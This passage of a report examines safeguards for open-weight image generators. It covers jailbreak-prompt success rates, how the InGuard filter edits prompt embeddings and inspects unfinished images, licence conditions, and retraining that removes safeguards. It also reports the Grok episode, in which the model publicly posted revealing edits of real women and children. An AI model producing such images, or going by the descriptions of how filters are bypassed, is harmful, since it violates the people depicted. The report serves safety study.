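| InternVL-U | 47.1% | 44.8% | 4.7% | 88.3% |

On four of the five models, plain descriptions produced more sexual pictures than either set of attack prompts. Both sets were tuned against older versions of Stable Diffusion and may not suit newer models. The MMA-Diffusion results alone would suggest that Qwen-Image-2512 almost never draws pornography, although it did so for half of the plain descriptions.

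FLUX.2 klein is the exception, since Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded more often than plain ones, perhaps because Black Forest Labs trained the model itself to avoid nudity. An attack success rate is still informative for safeguards in the weights, which remain when the user leaves out the checker. But the Ring-A-Bell figures may rest on very few pictures; for example, 52.8% fits 19 out of 36.

The sexual and gore columns are not directly comparable, because the researchers defined harm more broadly for gore. A sexual picture counted as harmful only if it showed explicit nudity or a sexual act, but some of the sexual prompts ask only for lingerie or suggestive poses. Pictures that showed only what those prompts asked for therefore counted as safe, so the rates for openly pornographic requests are probably higher than those in the table. For gore, any visible blood, skeleton or zombie counted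 as harmful, so the 72% to 91% may include pictures that many policies would allow.

The judge seems fairly reliable under these definitions. In a manual check of about 1,000 pictures, more than 98% of its labels were correct.

These figures fit earlier results. None of the open-weight models in UniSAFE refused any request, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated harmful images for most of OVERT's harmful prompts even with a safety checker on.

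### How InGuard works

Wang and colleagues also built InGuard, a safeguard for operators who want to offer an open-weight model to the public. It reuses numbers the generator already calculates and works in three stages.

In the first stage, InGuard averages the token vectors that the generator's text encoder has already produced and passes the result to a small classifier, which gives the prompt separate grades for sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters. InGuard blocks the worst prompts, sends risky ones to the second stage, and leaves the rest unchanged.

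The second stage edits the vectors of risky prompts. The researchers put the vectors for relevant forbidden concepts, such as "blood" or "corpse", into the columns of a matrix C and calculate

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P gives the part of it that lies along the forbidden concepts, and multiplying by I − P gives the remainder. To find out which words carry the harm, the program replaces one word at a time and encodes the prompt again. If p₋ᵢ is the average vector without word i, the program calculates

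dᵢ = ‖(I − P) p₋ᵢ‖

A large dᵢ compared with the values for the other words suggests that word i was responsible for the forbidden meaning. The program then mixes the word's original vector pᵢ with a cleaned version p̂ᵢ:

p̃ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) pᵢ + γᵢ p̂ᵢ

The weight γᵢ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the word looks more suspicious. This avoids a sharp cutoff, where one word keeps its whole meaning and a slightly more suspicious one loses it. The measure is only a rule of thumb, because replacing one word also changes how the encoder represents the others.

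In the third stage, a detector inspects the unfinished picture. One flow-matching step straight from time t to 0, using the current velocity v, gives an immediate estimate of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = x_t − t·v

The estimate is rough, but it shows recognisable content long before the picture is finished. InGuard checks the estimate after 44% to 50% of the steps and stops the generation if it finds a violation.

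The study compared InGuard with two ordinary filters, one for prompts and one for finished images. The safety rate is the share of all 10,000 test prompts, including harmless ones, that were rejected or produced a safe image. The disturbance rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocked or visibly altered.

| Generator | Safety, no guardrail | Safety, ordinary filters | Safety, InGuard | Disturbance, ordinary filters | Disturbance, InGuard |
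|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2 klein base 9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

Both systems removed nearly all the harmful pictures, so InGuard's main advantage is that it interferes less with harmless requests. Some of that advantage comes from its settings. The ordinary prompt filter blocked all prompts that were strongly suggestive or more explicit, whereas InGuard blocked only the most explicit sexual prompts and tried to edit the others.

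The disturbance rate also leaves out a large group of users, because it covers only requests where both the prompt and the original picture were harmless. For example, it excludes a shop that wants pictures for a lingerie catalogue, because the prompt counts as risky even when the picture is acceptable. InGuard's classifier flagged between 35% and 47% of all requests whose unprotected picture was safe. Wang and colleagues report no disturbance rate for the flagged requests that their benchmark also labels risky.

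Among the flagged prompts that had produced harmful pictures, editing led to a safe picture in 30% of cases on HunyuanImage-2.1 and 68% on FLUX.2 klein. SAFREE, the older steering method, did so in 21% to 58% of cases across the five models. Since editing alone was not enough, most of InGuard's remaining protection must come from rejections, although the paper doesn't give a rejection rate.

The classifiers were also trained on data generated by the same process as the test prompts, which favours both systems. The researchers leave deliberately disguised prompts for future work. InGuard doesn't change the generator's weights, so it protects a website that runs it but doesn't restrict anyone who downloads the model without it.

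### What developers build in and what they require

Developers can influence how people use a model on their own computers in two ways, by changing the model before release or by setting conditions in the licence. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company did both for its FLUX.2 models, focusing on child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

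The company first filtered nudity, pornography and known abuse images out of the training data. It then trained the models further to suppress certain concepts in pictures made from text and in edits of uploaded photographs. This may explain why FLUX.2 klein produced the fewest sexual pictures in the tests by Wang and colleagues but about as much gore as most of the others. The difference could also come from the architecture or other features of the training data.

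The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists neither training data nor a data sheet for FLUX.2 dev, the largest of the open FLUX.2 models. Outside researchers therefore can't inspect the filtering and can only observe the images the model generates.

Before release, Black Forest Labs hired the testing company Cinder to look for prompts and photo edits that produced either kind of forbidden picture. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, and people labelled the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its five open models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The additional training had reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

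The company published the rates only relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so the actual harmful-output rates remain unknown. A tenth of Hunyuan's rate would be 5% if that rate were 50%, but 0.5% if it were 5%. The gap is also much wider than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where HunyuanImage-2.1 produced about two and a half times as many sexual pictures as FLUX.2 klein. The two results are compatible because Cinder looked for identifiable people and apparent children, and a naked adult who doesn't exist would not normally count. "Ten times safer" therefore applies only to those two harms, not to everything a checker might block.

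The licence conditions differ from model to model, even within one company:

| Model | Access | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | download, Apache 2.0 licence | included and encouraged |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | download, non-commercial licence | included; the licence requires filters or manual review |
| FLUX.2 dev | download, non-commercial licence | included; the licence requires filters or manual review |
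| FLUX.2 pro | the company's API | the company runs them |

The filters supplied with the downloads check both prompts and images for sexual and protected content, so they cover more than Stable Diffusion's original checker. But Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the information page for the smallest model, only encourages operators to use them. The page also forbids some uses, such as making intimate images without consent, but says that nothing on it restricts or modifies the model's Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't limit how people may use the software. The company's conditions are therefore weakest for the model that needs the least powerful computer, although the company's own tests found the fewest vulnerabilities in the klein family.

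Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence for the 9B model requires users to maintain content filters or review the output for unlawful and infringing content. The company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require paying customers to either run filters or review each picture before they distribute or display it.

These conditions are hard to enforce against someone working alone. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, the company may contact known operators at random to check that they have filters or a review process. Such checks can reach a business that offers the model to customers, but the company cannot know who runs a copy at home.

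Black Forest Labs filters prompts, uploaded images and outputs on its own API, using its own filters and others from Microsoft and Hive, a moderation company. NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, a page about an earlier FLUX model, explains that API customers could adjust the gore filter but couldn't change or remove the filters for child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A user who downloaded the model could run it without any of these filters.

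Different companies may host the same open model with different protections. In *flux 2 klein 4b*, NVIDIA tells users to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. A rejection rate for "FLUX.2 klein" therefore describes only the installation tested.

Some releases fall between open and closed. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) describes the company's newest image model, which is available through an API but which businesses can also license, retrain and run on their own machines. The developer knows who these licensees are and has a contract with them, but it no longer controls the filters directly.

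### Further training

Safeguards in a model's weights are harder to remove than a separate checker, but users of an open-weight model can train it further. They often do this for ordinary reasons, such as teaching the model a product's appearance or an artist's own style. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, which people can share as a separate file.

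The same methods can teach a model something its developer left out or suppressed. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards withstand such retraining, but expects them to raise the skill, data and computing power an abuser needs. This is plausible, particularly if the filtering removed most of the relevant pictures, because the user would then have to supply new ones. But the reduction of 77% to 98% applies to the model as released, and nobody can infer from it how much protection remains after retraining.

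An older comparison, Schneider and Hagendorff's *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), gives some indirect evidence. They tested the five most downloaded versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, a general site for AI models, and the five most downloaded on Civit AI, where users share versions they have retrained. They generated 24,000 pictures in all from 50 prompts about nudity, violence and public figures, and classified them with Hive's moderation service.

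None of the ten models refused any prompts, and on average 64.5% of the pictures were harmful. The Civit AI versions produced a higher share of harmful pictures than those from Hugging Face. The share ranged from 45% for Stable Diffusion 3 to 82% for Epic Realism, a Civit AI version.

The retrained versions that people downloaded were thus less safe, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from retraining, because the two groups started from different base models and Stable Diffusion 3 was also the newest of the ten. A direct test would measure one model's harmful-output rate on explicit prompts before and after a fixed amount of retraining. Researchers would also have to report how many pictures and how much computing time the retraining took, since enough retraining will probably defeat any safeguard.

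That cost appears to be falling. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduced an open-weight model in October 2026 that can run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The release includes a base version meant for further training, which common training programs supported from the first day. These features make the model useful to small businesses and artists, but the developer can't prevent people with bad intentions from using them too.

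### The case for and against open release

One argument for open release is that outsiders can study the safeguards. Rando and colleagues had the code and stored vectors of Stable Diffusion's checker, so they could show that it ignored violence. They point out that OpenAI had not published the exact concepts DALL·E blocked, so nobody outside the company could do the same for DALL·E. Open weights also let researchers switch the filters off and measure h directly, which they can't do with a closed model.

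Local control is a second benefit. A user can edit family photographs on a laptop without sending them to a company. Black Forest Labs also mentions organisations that must keep their data on their own systems. A museum or medical publisher whose legitimate pictures a hosted service keeps rejecting can choose a filter that suits its work. Black Forest Labs also argues that open models support competition, and it reports more than 400 million downloads of open models to which its founders contributed.

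The main argument against open release is that the developer can't undo it. Black Forest Labs states that it cannot fully withdraw a model if somebody discovers a vulnerability after release. It asks websites to take down harmful services built on its models, and sites such as Hugging Face and Civit AI can remove add-ons made for abuse. Neither measure affects copies that people have already saved. On a private computer, there may also be no log of what the user requested and no account to suspend.

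This matters most for sexual images of children, where a single picture is already a serious harm. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025), Black Forest Labs joined the British child protection charity in March 2025 and gained access to its technical tools. The company has since worked with the charity to remove known abuse images from its training data. This removes one source of such content, but a model can still combine harmless elements into a new abusive picture that won't match any list of known images.

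Developers reply that each release should be judged by the risk it adds. If models with weaker safeguards are already freely available, an abuser gains little from one with better safeguards. Cinder tested rival models partly to support this comparison. The argument is reasonable for a model that is no better than its rivals at making convincing pictures, but a more capable model can add risk even if it complies less often. In 2024, Schneider and Hagendorff found that most pictures of public figures were too unrealistic, or looked too little like the person, to be useful for abuse, and they warned that this could change. FLUX 3 Image Klein can now combine up to ten reference pictures and edit selected parts of an image.

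The case against open release also depends on how well closed services use their control. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Users often didn't need to disguise their requests. Grok's operator ran both the model and the filters, and could have blocked such edits from the start.

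After a public outcry, the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A closed service can make such a change for all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make people switch to it. But the episode also shows that a closed model may have a high harmful-output rate on explicit prompts for as long as its operator tolerates it. An open model with nudity filtered out of its training data could have a lower rate on the same prompts.

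Users and hosts are easier to regulate than a downloaded model. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. British law prohibits making or possessing realistic indecent images of children, whatever tool produced them, and the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal material, and the AI Act requires providers of image generators, including open-source ones, to make their output detectable as artificial. FLUX.2 klein comes with example code for an invisible watermark, but a user who runs the model with other software can leave that out as well.
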